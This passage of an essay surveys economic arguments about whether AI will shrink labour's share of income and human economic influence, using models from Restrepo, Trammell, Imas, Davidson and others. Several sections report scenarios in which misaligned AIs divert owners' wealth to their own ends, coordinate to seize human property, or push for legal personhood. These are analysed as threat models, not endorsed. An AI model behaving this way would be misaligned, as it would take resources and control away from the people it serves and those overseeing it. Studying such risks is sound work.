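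Restrepo puts numbers on the bound using estimates of how much computing a human brain does. The high end is about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 8 × 10²⁷ for 8 billion people. If computers reached a total of 10³⁰ operations a second, the labour share could be at most about 0.8 percent. At 10⁵⁴, a long-run estimate that Restrepo cites, the maximum would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

Restrepo puts current computing capacity at about 10²¹, far below human compute, so the formula does not yet imply a small labour share. Reaching 10³⁰ would take about thirty doublings. By Restrepo's figures, compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. At that pace, thirty doublings would take about eighty years, or thirty years if compute doubled every year.

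The percentage for any given date is very uncertain, because the amount of computing a brain does may be a poor estimate of how much an AI needs to do a person's job. If replacing a person took a thousand times as much computing as a brain does, the bound at 10³⁰ would be 89 percent. If compute grows without limit, the amount needed to replace a person affects only how long the labour share takes to disappear.

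Wages can rise even as labour's share of income vanishes. In the two-task economy, the wage doubles from 0.5 without AI to 1 when AI does everything, while the labour share falls from 100 percent to almost nothing, so workers are relatively disempowered despite earning more. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that wages and the labour share can also move in opposite directions in more conventional models. The outcome there depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace people with AI as their relative costs change. More AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of income.

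In Restrepo's model, the income that workers don't receive goes to whoever owns the compute.

### Whether workers gain

Restrepo argues that workers as a group gain from AI. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. Constant returns would let them produce as much per person as before, so they could earn the old average wage there. If they added less than that to output in the AI economy, moving them to the zone would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their average wage in the AI economy must be at least as high as the old one.

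The guarantee covers the average, not each occupation, so some skills can lose value while others gain. It also compares the AI economy with one that has no compute at all, although today's economy already uses a great deal. In *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite evidence that wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

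The two-task economy supports them. Going from no AI to full automation doubles the wage, but going from AI that can do only analysis to AI that can do both tasks cuts it from 5 to 1, even though output more than doubles. Workers lose the premium they had earned because only they could do repairs. In Restrepo's own analysis of the transition, the wage also drops abruptly if AI can do a worker's last protected task as soon as someone works out how.

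If AI could do both tasks from the start and only compute was scarce, workers would suffer no sudden loss. The wage would rise gradually from 0.5 to 1 before firms started using AI for repairs, at 400 units of compute, and would then stay at 1. So whether workers lose on the way to full automation depends partly on whether compute or AI's abilities limit automation.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would keep being paid what they add to output. If AI shareholders gained overwhelming political power, they could change how income is distributed, and people might need government transfers to live on. Restrepo's wage formula assumes that competitive markets keep working no matter who holds power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect the distribution of power to change the rules.

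Another weak point in Restrepo's model is its constant returns when compute and labour grow together, because scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could still limit growth. Thompson and colleagues also note that the model assumes fixed proportions, although people buy different things as they get richer, including more health care, education and entertainment. If this spending moved toward work that only people could do, it might support labour's share of income for longer.

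Their comment makes Restrepo's result more robust in one respect. They show that the economy can grow without limit even if AI can't do every kind of work, as long as it can do enough of the work that growth depends on. A few exclusively human occupations would not necessarily hold the economy back or give people a lasting share of its growth.

### If compute stops growing, or new tasks keep appearing

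The labour share tends to zero only because compute grows forever. If compute stopped growing, the share would settle at a positive level. With Restrepo's high estimate of the brain's compute, people could earn up to half of all income if total compute stopped at 8 × 10²⁷, but at most 0.8 percent if it stopped at 10³⁰.

Thompson and colleagues give reasons to expect a slowdown. Annual improvement in the performance of conventional processors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Graphics chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Without further gains in efficiency, more compute would require proportionally more spending. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of computer vision, which estimates that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

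Slower progress in chips alone would not protect workers if algorithms kept improving. Better algorithms lower α, so each person is worth less compute and the bound falls even when Q stays the same. Thompson and colleagues report that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. Labour would keep a sizable share of income only if progress in both chips and algorithms stalled before AI labour became abundant.

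Another possibility is that AI never learns some essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends the model to physical work, which people find easy but which takes robots a great deal of computing. If AI can never do some essential physical work, and output combines physical and cognitive work as in the two-task economy, the labour share stays at a positive constant. This is the case in the table where AI does only analysis, so people keep half of all income and their wages rise as compute grows.

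This can last under unlimited growth in compute only if the cost of automating the physical task is infinite, not just very high, which is a strong assumption about work that human bodies already do. Bara accepts that if the cost were finite, growing compute would eventually automate the task. The labour share can also stay positive if compute is bounded and too scarce to replace the people who do the physical work. The difficulty of robotics could therefore protect workers for a long time, but perhaps not permanently.

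People have also kept inventing new kinds of work. Smith points out that human jobs have become more varied over centuries of automation and that nobody was a digital marketer in 1950. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every type of valuable work, including types that don't exist yet, which would rule out new work as a permanent refuge. If that assumption is wrong and new tasks keep appearing faster than AI learns them, people can keep earning a premium.

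The premium can hold up the labour share, though, only if the new tasks are bottlenecks. A stream of new crafts or entertainments that the economy could grow without would keep people busy and might pay well for a while, but its share of income would still tend to zero. We can't infer from the growing variety of human jobs in the past whether the next new tasks will be bottlenecks.

### People who cost more than they contribute

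In Restrepo's model, another hour of human work always adds something. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, disputes this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He accepts that comparative advantage leaves some profitable trade between people and AI in principle, but argues that people are unreliable and that employing them could be more trouble than the trade is worth. Similarly, few businesses would want to hire twelve-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour.

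The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that people would slow down a business built around AI, because the AI would have to correct their errors and wait for work it could have done much faster. Duvenaud also expects that involving people in anything important would look irresponsible, like a hospital letting a visiting child perform surgery.

In terms of Restrepo's model, their objection amounts to subtracting a loss from each worker's contribution. A repairer in the two-task economy saves four units of compute. If the repairer's slowness leaves three units idle, their contribution falls from 1 to 0.25, and so does the most an employer would pay them. If it leaves five units idle, employing them reduces output even if they work for free. Comparative advantage can't protect their job, because it assumes that people and AI can trade without such losses.

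How much this matters depends on how closely people have to work with AI. A slow person in the middle of a fast automated process can hold up far more compute than they save, and the problem gets worse as AI speeds up. A potter who sells directly to customers doesn't delay any such process. The objection may therefore apply less to supplementary work than to human jobs in bottleneck work, where people add to what AI produces in Restrepo's model. Neither speaker measures these losses, so their size remains a guess. But if they are large, people would lose their remaining part in important decisions well before AI took over every craft or service.

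### Wages too low to live on

Even if people remain worth hiring, their wages may not cover food. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, argues that this is likely in the long run. AI adds workers and investment adds machines, but the supply of some essential resources, such as land, doesn't grow with them. Each worker then has less land and adds less to output. In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence, because hunger eventually reduces the number of workers. With AI workers, the minimum would instead be their running costs, which are lower because they don't need food.

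How quickly wages fall depends on the share of income that goes to landowners. In the standard production function that Barnett uses, if that share is a tenth and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, the wage falls by half. If they grow a millionfold, it falls by three quarters. Barnett expects that better technology may make up for these losses for many years, but argues that technological progress must eventually run into physical limits, after which growth in the number of AI workers would keep pushing wages down.

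In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Philip Trammell explains how full automation could affect wages. If AI is a perfect substitute for people and returns to scale are constant, wages stop growing, as they do in Restrepo's basic model. If returns are decreasing, wages fall. If people and AI still complement each other a little, or if larger economies are more productive, wages can rise. Labour's share of income falls in almost every model. Trammell thinks scarce natural resources have only a weak effect at present, because only a small part of income is spent on them.

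Wages can also fall without any shortage of land. In another of Trammell's models, firms can use capital either to equip human workers or to build robots that work alone. As the robots become more productive, firms move capital to them and leave people with fewer tools. If workers and their tools are equally important in human production, the wage halves each time the robots' productivity doubles. But wages rise if the technology that helps people improves as fast as the robots do.

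Restrepo's guarantee that the average wage will not fall doesn't apply in either case, because it requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. People who moved to a zone without AI would need land and tools there, and would have to outbid the AI economy for both. Restrepo acknowledges this exception but expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Rents may make up for lower wages if people own the scarce resources, but this is little help to someone who owns none.

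Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. These guesses are not results of the model, and they concern only wages. In *Life after work* (2025), a post for the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect living standards to rise sharply while wages collapse, because people also receive income from other sources, such as investments.

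## Goods and services people want from other people

Restrepo's cap on wages depends on the assumption that AI can do any valuable work with enough compute. But people sometimes buy a service because another person provides it. People go to concerts partly to watch someone play, and a visit from a robot may not count as company. If the person is part of what buyers want, no amount of compute can supply the same thing. Such human work might then take a growing share of spending as AI makes everything else cheap.

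### Why spending could shift toward people

Imas makes this case in detail in the essay *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), and credits Seb Krier, Adam Ozimek and others with earlier versions. Imas expects growth in a "relational sector", in which part of the value of a good or service comes from the person who provides it. This sector includes artists and tailors, but also nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff.

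One reason to expect this sector to grow is Baumol's effect. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, while a factory worker makes far more in an hour. To keep people cutting hair, barbers' pay has to keep up with factory pay, so haircuts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying nearly as many, haircuts take a larger share of spending because barbers have not become more productive. Economists usually call this a cost disease, but Imas welcomes it as a source of jobs.

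The other reason is that people want different things as they get richer. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers worked in farming, and now fewer than 2 percent do, because people can eat only so much. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors, and changing prices about a quarter. Overall, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in 2022, and the gap was wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

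Baumol's effect may do less to raise pay in an economy run by AI. Barbers' pay rose because barbers could leave for better jobs. If AI does the factory and office work, barbers no longer have those jobs to leave for, and the people who lost them may want to cut hair too. Pay would then rise only if demand for human services grew faster than the number of people offering them.

### What buyers pay for human-made work

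When asked, most people say they prefer human work. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports a survey in which 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same paintings as less beautiful and less valuable when they were labeled as machine-made. But people can say they would pay more, or rate a painting as more valuable, without spending any money.

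Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, also measured readers' willingness to pay. They gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew an AI had. Partway through, readers stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text for it. A random draw then set the price, so nobody could gain by misstating their limit.

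Readers who knew that an AI wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than other readers did, but they offered about as much money and time to read the ending. The average offers differed by 1.1 percent in money and 1.7 percent in time, and neither difference was statistically significant. Even the 36.6 percent who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so. Readers made their offers halfway through the story, so the result may not apply to deciding whether to start an AI-written story.

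Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, went further and let people compete with AI in three studies with 1,025 participants in total. The human designers improved simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. They had three rounds of changes and could test each version. In the AI-only condition, a language model wrote one instruction for the same agent and tested nothing. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game instead of the plain original, and 37 cents for a human-designed one. Professional designers and content creators also lost to the AI, though by less.

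Telling buyers who had designed each game made no detectable difference. Across the studies, the AI's games led by 6.8 cents among buyers who did not know the designer and by 6.0 cents among buyers who did. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their payment didn't help the human-made games either. Yet 81 percent of the designers in the first study would have paid to have their game posted on a public website. People might therefore keep making games even if hardly anyone bought them, but they would not earn a living from it.

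These buyers spent about a minute with a game by a stranger, who had also used an AI to write the code. The experiment therefore tests whether people value human direction, not whether they value handmade work or a relationship with its maker. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that knowing the maker might bring out a preference that a label does not.

The best evidence for a human premium comes from art prints. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for prints that differed in how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print, but only 21 percent to the value of an AI-made one. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described buyers paying real money and valuing a unique human print much more highly than a unique AI print. The price of the human print fell a lot when there were 500 copies. (Imas also said in the interview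 that the number of copies made no difference to the AI print, which is hard to reconcile with the 21 percent.)

The premium also depends on what people compare the work with. In experiments summarised by Columbia Business School, human-made art gained value when people saw it beside art labelled as AI-made, but not when they judged it without any reference to AI. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports that AI-generated pictures raised sales on an image platform but displaced human creators.

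Buyers seem willing to pay extra for a unique object that connects them to a particular person, and much less willing to do so for digital work that anyone can copy. A lesson or a massage is more like the unique object, which supports Imas's argument. But these experiments cover pictures, stories and games, while most of the jobs in Imas's relational sector are in care, teaching and hospitality. Imas points out that such services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That figure does not show that customers insist on a person, because most of these services have no good machine alternative yet.

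### When a higher price means a larger share

If the preference is real, whether human services take a growing or shrinking share of total spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between human services and everything else people buy. If it is 1, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of human services makes people buy about 1 percent less of them relative to other goods, so the share stays the same. If it is below 1, people cut back by less than the price rises, and the share grows. If it is above 1, they cut back by more, and the share shrinks.

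With a constant elasticity σ, the share s follows from the starting share s₀ and the factor p by which the relative price rises:

s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × p^(1 − σ).

If buyers spend 20 percent of their money on human-made goods and services, the ratio of that spending to their other spending is 0.25. Suppose the relative price of human-made goods and services then rises 100-fold. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the spending ratio rises by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, to 2.5. The human-made share of spending is then 2.5/3.5, or about 71 percent.

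| Elasticity | Human-made purchases relative to other goods | Share of these buyers' spending | Share of all spending if they control 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one tenth of the starting ratio | 71% | 3.6% |
| 1 | one hundredth | 20% | 1% |
| 1.5 | one thousandth | 2.4% | 0.12% |

Baumol's effect therefore increases the human share only if the elasticity is below 1. At 1.5 the share collapses, even though an hour of human service buys 100 times as many machine-made goods as before. A violinist could live very comfortably in that economy even if all violinists together earned almost none of its total income.

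The calculation leaves out Imas's income effect, which would raise the share at any given price if richer people want more human company. It also assumes that the elasticity stays constant while prices change enormously. Imas told Patel that economists have no data on consumers' demand elasticities, and proposed measuring how much more people would pay to keep a person in each part of a service.

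### New things to spend money on

Trammell sets out the strongest theoretical case for a large human share, and then argues against it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). The case starts from an invented formula for how satisfied people are with K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

In this example, machine-made goods can add at most 10 to satisfaction and human services at most 1, so people don't have an unusually strong preference for human services. If everyone has one unit of each, people spend about 9 percent of their money on human services. If machine-made goods then become ten times as plentiful, that share rises to about 99 percent, because people have so many machine-made goods that one more adds almost nothing to their satisfaction, while a concert adds as much as before.

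However, the formula assumes that machines only make more of the same. If inventions raise the limit from 10 to 100 and give the extra goods new uses, the same tenfold increase lowers the human share from 9 percent to about 1 percent. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predict that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and will spend the rest of their money on singers. But people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still earn a negligible share. All of arts, entertainment and recreation makes up 1.1 percent of the American economy, and the sector's wages amount to less than 0.6 percent.

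New products can also take sales from something that nobody can truly copy. Only the Coca-Cola Company can make Coca-Cola, but the original drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth. People only had to prefer the new sodas some of the time.

Imas replies that Trammell is asking about the distant limit, whereas the essay on scarcity is about where people in rich countries will spend and work once AI has made ordinary goods cheap. Imas concedes that labour's share of income may fall, but expects it to remain substantial. Imas sees what billionaires buy today, such as handmade clothes and the services of private chefs, as a preview of what everyone might want.

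Trammell disputes this in a comment on the essay, arguing that billionaires today can choose only from the goods that exist today. Nobody could have predicted how an American on $40,000 a year would spend money by studying someone in medieval England with forty times the average income. Trammell also cites research by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of income fell because technology kept creating new uses for capital. Imas told Patel that changes in accounting may explain the fall.

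Trammell's argument is better for the long run, because people are unlikely to run out of machine-made things to want when AI can invent new products. Imas's is more convincing for the next few decades, when care and teaching matter more than singing.

### Whether compute can replace the human touch

Restrepo uses examples from health care to defend the assumption that compute can make up for a missing human touch. One example is an AI therapist that works as well as the best human therapists, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. Restrepo doubts that many patients would still insist on a person, and also asks whether parents would refuse to let a superior AI doctor treat their sick child because it lacked the human touch.

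This is surely right for the sick child, because the parents want a cure. It is much less convincing when the buyer wants something only a person can give. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch chess programs, although the programs are far stronger. More compute would improve the programs' games, but they still wouldn't be games between people. Imas illustrates the distinction with horses, which people could replace because they only wanted the ride. Human services can avoid being replaced in the same way only if the result itself is worth less without the person.

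People probably want both a result and another person's involvement from most services. A patient in therapy wants to feel better, and may also want another person to know and care how they feel. Imas acknowledges that people might come to prefer AI therapists as they get used to them. Restrepo thinks people may still do live performance and hospitality work.

AI could also draw customers away without imitating people. In the Forethought essay, Trammell points out that enjoying another person's company takes time. Someone who prefers driverless taxis would not take a taxi with a human driver even if the ride were free, and people with astonishing entertainment at home might likewise skip a free concert. Restrepo's prediction that people will spend very little of their income on the human touch could therefore hold even if he is wrong that compute can reproduce it.

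### Whose spending counts

The last column of the elasticity table assumes that people control only 5 percent of all spending. If they spend 71 percent of their share on one another, human services take about 3.6 percent of total spending, and even if they spend all of it that way, the figure is only 5 percent. Patel points out this limit in the interview with Imas and Trammell. Only people want the barista to be human, and AI-run firms that build factories for other AI-run firms have no reason to care whether a human does the work.

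Human services can't sustain people's spending by themselves either. Suppose people start with 5 percent of all spending, and their only income is what others pay for their services. They spend 71 percent on one another, and the rest goes to AI-run firms that buy nothing from people. Their share falls to 3.6 percent in the next round, then 2.6, then 1.8. To stay at 5 percent, they need a steady income from outside the niche, through ownership or public transfers.

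Some of the money that people control will not go to human services. Patel notes that Mark Zuckerberg may pay for dancers and martial arts instructors, but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which builds data centers. Trammell argues that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most and eventually hold most of the wealth. Imas counters that rich industrialists have usually spent or given away their fortunes because they wanted admiration as well as money. But their heirs and foundations did much of that spending after they died.

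### What the income would buy

In the most favorable case, people control all spending and 71 percent of it goes to human services. Carers, performers and craftspeople would then receive most of the economy's income. They could buy shares in energy companies and pay for political campaigns, and governments would depend on them for taxes. This would give people substantial influence if the income were spread among many of them. If most of it went to a few famous entertainers, influence over the future would be about as concentrated as if labour's share had vanished, as Trammell notes in the Forethought essay. Influence would also be about that concentrated if labour's share settled below 5 percent.

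The work itself would give people little bargaining power. If every musician, waiter and potter stopped working, their customers would miss them, but power stations, weapons factories and AI laboratories would keep running. To gain influence over energy, defence or AI development, these workers would have to use their earnings, and they would be competing with whoever already owned those industries.

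A job can also keep its human contact after AI has taken over the judgement. Imas describes a doctor whose tasks are all automated except delivering the diagnosis and supporting the patient. If patients pay extra for that, the job belongs to the relational sector and may be secure and well paid. But the AI makes the diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to question it.

Courts and parliaments are different, because part of what people want from a judge or legislator is a human decision. If people kept insisting on this, their preference would protect human authority directly, however little judges and legislators earned. Trammell told Patel that this insistence is probably transitional, because AI-run political systems would tend to outcompete others once they became much more efficient. That prediction depends on how strongly political systems compete and whether voters can legally reserve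 these posts for humans.

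## People who own an economy run by AI

If wages become a tiny share of all income, as Restrepo's bound implies, people will need income from property to keep paying for human musicians and carers. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), host Daniel Filan imagines such a world around 2100, in which AIs do basically all the work and people live off the land and companies they own.

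Kulveit and colleagues infer that people will lose economic influence because they will lose their wages. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies that if AIs earned no wages, all income would still go to people, as the owners of capital. People wouldn't have to understand the new economy to keep up with it, because superhuman AI could invest for them.

### If AIs earn wages

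The objection can hold even if AIs do earn wages. Manufacturers can make more compute quickly, so the number of AI workers could grow until competition drives their pay down to the cost of running them. Each AI would then spend everything it earned on compute and save nothing. Davidson thinks that if AIs earned more, governments could easily tax the income at over 50 percent and give the money to people.

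A commenter on Davidson's post objected that the same reasoning would prove that companies never grow, since competition pushes their revenue towards their costs too. Some companies still earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't be exactly at the limit, but expected them to come close. Another comment compared taxing AI income to taxing corporate profits, which is already hard, and suggested that AIs could make it difficult to tell their own consumption from business spending.

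Davidson's case for human influence depends on who has the money left over after costs. If people have all of it, the economy builds chip factories only because the chips eventually help to produce something people want. Davidson expects money to shape culture as well, since people would be the paying audience even if AI produced most of what they read and watch. Kulveit replied that consumers get many of their preferences from culture, so AI that produces most of it could shape what the owners want to buy. Davidson answered that people would own those AIs too.

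### How AIs could come to hold wealth

Competition alone doesn't explain why AIs would own anything. As Davidson points out, an owner can compete by letting an AI make as much money as possible, without any supervision, and keeping the proceeds. *How to Count AIs* gives one reason to share the proceeds. If the AI running a successful A-corp has goals of its own, the human owner might let it use some of the corporation's assets for those goals, as a kind of salary.

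Some writers would give AIs property rights for the sake of safety or growth. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that present law traps people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, no matter what the other side does. They argue that giving AIs rights to make contracts, hold property and sue would let the two sides make many small, mutually beneficial trades instead. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* recommends property and contract rights for AGIs on economic grounds.

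In a LessWrong discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that much depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. But comparative advantage can keep people in work while their share of income falls toward zero, as in Restrepo's model, so comparative advantage doesn't determine who ends up with the wealth.

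The law might also change under pressure from AIs themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin doubts that AIs would go without legal personhood forever if they were the most numerous, productive and persuasive beings in the economy, and Duvenaud agrees that a ban on it would be very unstable. Both are talking about the distant future, and Duvenaud admits that this part of the story is fuzzy.

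AIs could also control wealth that legally belongs to someone else. Davidson raises this possibility against his own argument. He suggests that imperfectly aligned AIs might make more and more decisions about production and consumption for people without serving their interests. People would then still own 100 percent of the wealth but direct a shrinking share of it.

### Ninety-nine years to parity

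Suppose people control 99 percent of all wealth and AIs control 1 percent. Human wealth grows by 5 percent a year and AI-controlled wealth by 10 percent. After t years, the ratio between them is

human wealth / AI wealth = 99 × (1.05/1.10)^t.

The ratio reaches 1 when t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05), which is about 99 years.

| Year | Human wealth | AI-controlled wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
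| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 1,135 | 117 | 90.6% |
| 100 | 13,019 | 13,781 | 48.6% |
| 150 | 149,290 | 1.6 million | 8.4% |
| 200 | 1.7 million | 190 million | 0.9% |

People never lose money in this example. By year 200 they are about 17,000 times as rich as they were at the start, but they control less than 1 percent of all wealth. The change would be easy to ignore for a long time, since people still have more than nine tenths of all wealth after 50 years.

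AIs don't have to be better investors than people to gain a growing share of wealth. If all wealth earns 10 percent a year, the wealth of people who spend half their returns will grow 5 percent a year, while that of AIs that reinvest everything will grow 10 percent. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a LessWrong post by the blogger Beren, argues that people with equally capable and fully loyal AIs would face no disadvantage in information and could keep most of the capital. Having such AIs would remove any difference in returns, but people would still have to limit their spending to keep their share.

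The time AIs take to match human wealth depends more on the gap between the two growth rates than on how much wealth AIs start with. If human wealth grows by 5 percent a year and AI wealth by 6 percent, parity takes about 485 years. If the rates are 50 and 100 percent, as might happen in an economy of self-replicating factories, it takes 16 years. Cutting AIs' starting wealth to a hundredth of the original amount only doubles the original wait, from 99 years to 198.

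If AIs start with nothing and can never acquire anything, their wealth never starts to grow. Davidson has this case in mind, but it requires preventing even small transfers of wealth to AIs. If AIs start with nothing but gain control of a thousandth of human wealth each year, through salaries, theft or unchecked spending, they match human wealth in about 85 years, with growth rates otherwise unchanged. That is sooner than if they had started with 1 percent and gained nothing more from people.

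Beren expects leaks of this kind because investors can't know in advance what each new business is worth, so they can't capture everything it produces. An independent AI could keep some of the rest. If the original owners lose 1 percent of their share in each "economic generation", they have half left after 69 generations. Beren thinks that incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, and at that rate their share would fall below 1 percent within seven generations. But most of what incumbents lose today goes to other people, such as the founders of new companies, so humanity's share falls only if AIs can keep what the owners lose.

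Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a similar outcome more formally. In their model, production needs physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and thinking, which either people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, physical capital becomes the bottleneck and its share of income tends to 100 percent. If AIs can accumulate physical capital too, the share they own also tends to 100 percent, even though they respect human property. The effect on people is the same as if foreigners owned that capital, because the income goes elsewhere.

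This result depends on how people use their capital. The human economy that Growiec and colleagues describe relies on human thinking, perhaps with AI as a tool, and stagnates beside the AI economy. People who rented their robots to the AI economy could earn the same return as AI owners. Their share would then fall only if they spent more of their income or paid more tax than those owners did.

Taxes could also work in people's favour. In the example where all wealth earns 10 percent, a 50 percent tax on AIs' investment income would cut the growth of AI wealth to 5 percent. The human share would stay at 99 percent even if people spent all the revenue. A government that could collect the tax would solve the problem, so control of the government matters more than the initial distribution of wealth.

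### Owners who neither produce nor decide

All these calculations assume that people can keep what they own. Duvenaud is not sure they can. A small group of people might formally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's while producing nothing and deciding nothing. The AIs and officials who ran it might not see why these owners deserved the proceeds. (The next section takes up the landowners and kings with whom Duvenaud compares them.)

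Duvenaud concedes, however, that no "slam-dunk story" rules out people "capturing some small rent forever". Keeping people alive would be very cheap, and property rights might well last. Even a small rent could be worth a great deal, since 1 percent of an economy a thousand times the size of today's is ten times today's total output. Such a rent could prevent absolute disempowerment while leaving people with little say over the other 99 percent.

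In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit argued that people would depend more on the state once they live off capital, because the state enforces both property and taxation. Davidson asked why this would differ from today, when the state already enforces everything. Another commenter answered that people who can work survive the loss of their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension may not. This seems right, and it applies even to very rich owners.

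Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs would have their own reasons to respect human property. The rest of the United States could easily seize Alaska's wealth of roughly $1 trillion, but that would make everyone else's property less secure and damage the economy. AIs with property would face the same problem if they robbed people, because any of them could be robbed next. Assadi also expects AI rights to encourage companies to solve alignment, since they would need AIs that willingly hand over part of their wages to cover the cost of training them.

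The argument fails if a single AI becomes powerful enough to need no one else, or if AIs coordinate so well that they can exclude people without endangering one another. Assadi puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent and expects AIs to join the human economy gradually. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, is much less confident. He thinks AIs could coordinate to take human property while respecting one another's, just as groups that lost power but kept their wealth have often had it taken from them.

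Even if Assadi is right, the proposal protects what people have but not their share of the total, because it gives AIs the property rights that start the process shown in the table. People might accept that tradeoff if it made violence less likely, but their share would probably fall unless they tax AIs or save as much as they do.

### When careful investors become a minority

Davidson also tries to construct the most plausible scenario in which everyone loses influence. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt those companies' models for customers. The AIs don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and using them brings large competitive advantages. People come to think it is fine for AIs to spend part of the economy's resources on their own preferences, even when those preferences have no value by human standards.

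Some sensible people invest in the stock market and keep control of their money for a while. But they have to use misaligned AI to maintain their share, and many of them dislike the business, so they start fewer AI companies. Those who do take part gradually adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. The sensible investors become a shrinking minority, while humanity's total share also falls. In the extreme case, an owner has to deploy AIs that divert more than 99 percent of the value they produce to their own ends and return the small remainder to the owner.

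Wealth is not enough to protect people here because most owners no longer want to keep their influence. Davidson also considers whether the scenario could happen if alignment were solved. The careful minority could then give an AI their values and let it invest for them, which should preserve their share of the world's wealth. But that share might be below 1 percent, and they could still lose any vote on how to use the rest.

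Davidson finds the scenario coherent and more convincing than expected, but unlikely on this scale. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The main reason is that a few dozen people would lead the most powerful states and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would see their own loss of power coming, and they would be few enough to agree on how to prevent it.

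The estimate comes from rough notes, not a model, and depends on what "solved alignment" means. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment can happen with AIs that do what their developers want and approve of, without any egregious failures. Davidson would still worry much less about that than about AI that seeks power. One of Kulveit's co-authors on the disempowerment paper replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI does as it pleases. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same. Even well-informed owners could lose control this way if they care little about what happens after the hundred years.

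### Humanity's share and most people's share

Davidson's objection is about people as a group, so it gives little reassurance to anyone who owns nothing. Davidson also expects AI to concentrate economic power heavily, and American share ownership gives an idea of the extent. According to figures in Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the poorer half own 1 percent.

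The following table applies that distribution to all the wealth that people own and compares it with equal ownership.

| Human ownership | Humanity's share of all wealth | Share of the poorer half |
|---|---|---|
| People own everything, distributed like American shares | 100% | 1% |
| People own half, distributed like American shares | 50% | 0.5% |
| People own a tenth, distributed equally | 10% | 5% |

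In the last case, AIs would own nine tenths of the world, but the poorer half of humanity would still own five times as much of it as in the first case. Humans could therefore own a large share of the economy even if almost everyone had lost their economic influence. It may make little difference to a person with no shares whether an AI or a human stranger owns everything.

Trammell and Patel expect the distribution to become still more unequal. When production requires both workers and machines, extra capital raises wages and lowers the return on capital, which limits inequality. Full automation removes that limit. If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equality and 1 means that one person receives everything. The highest national figure on record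 is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

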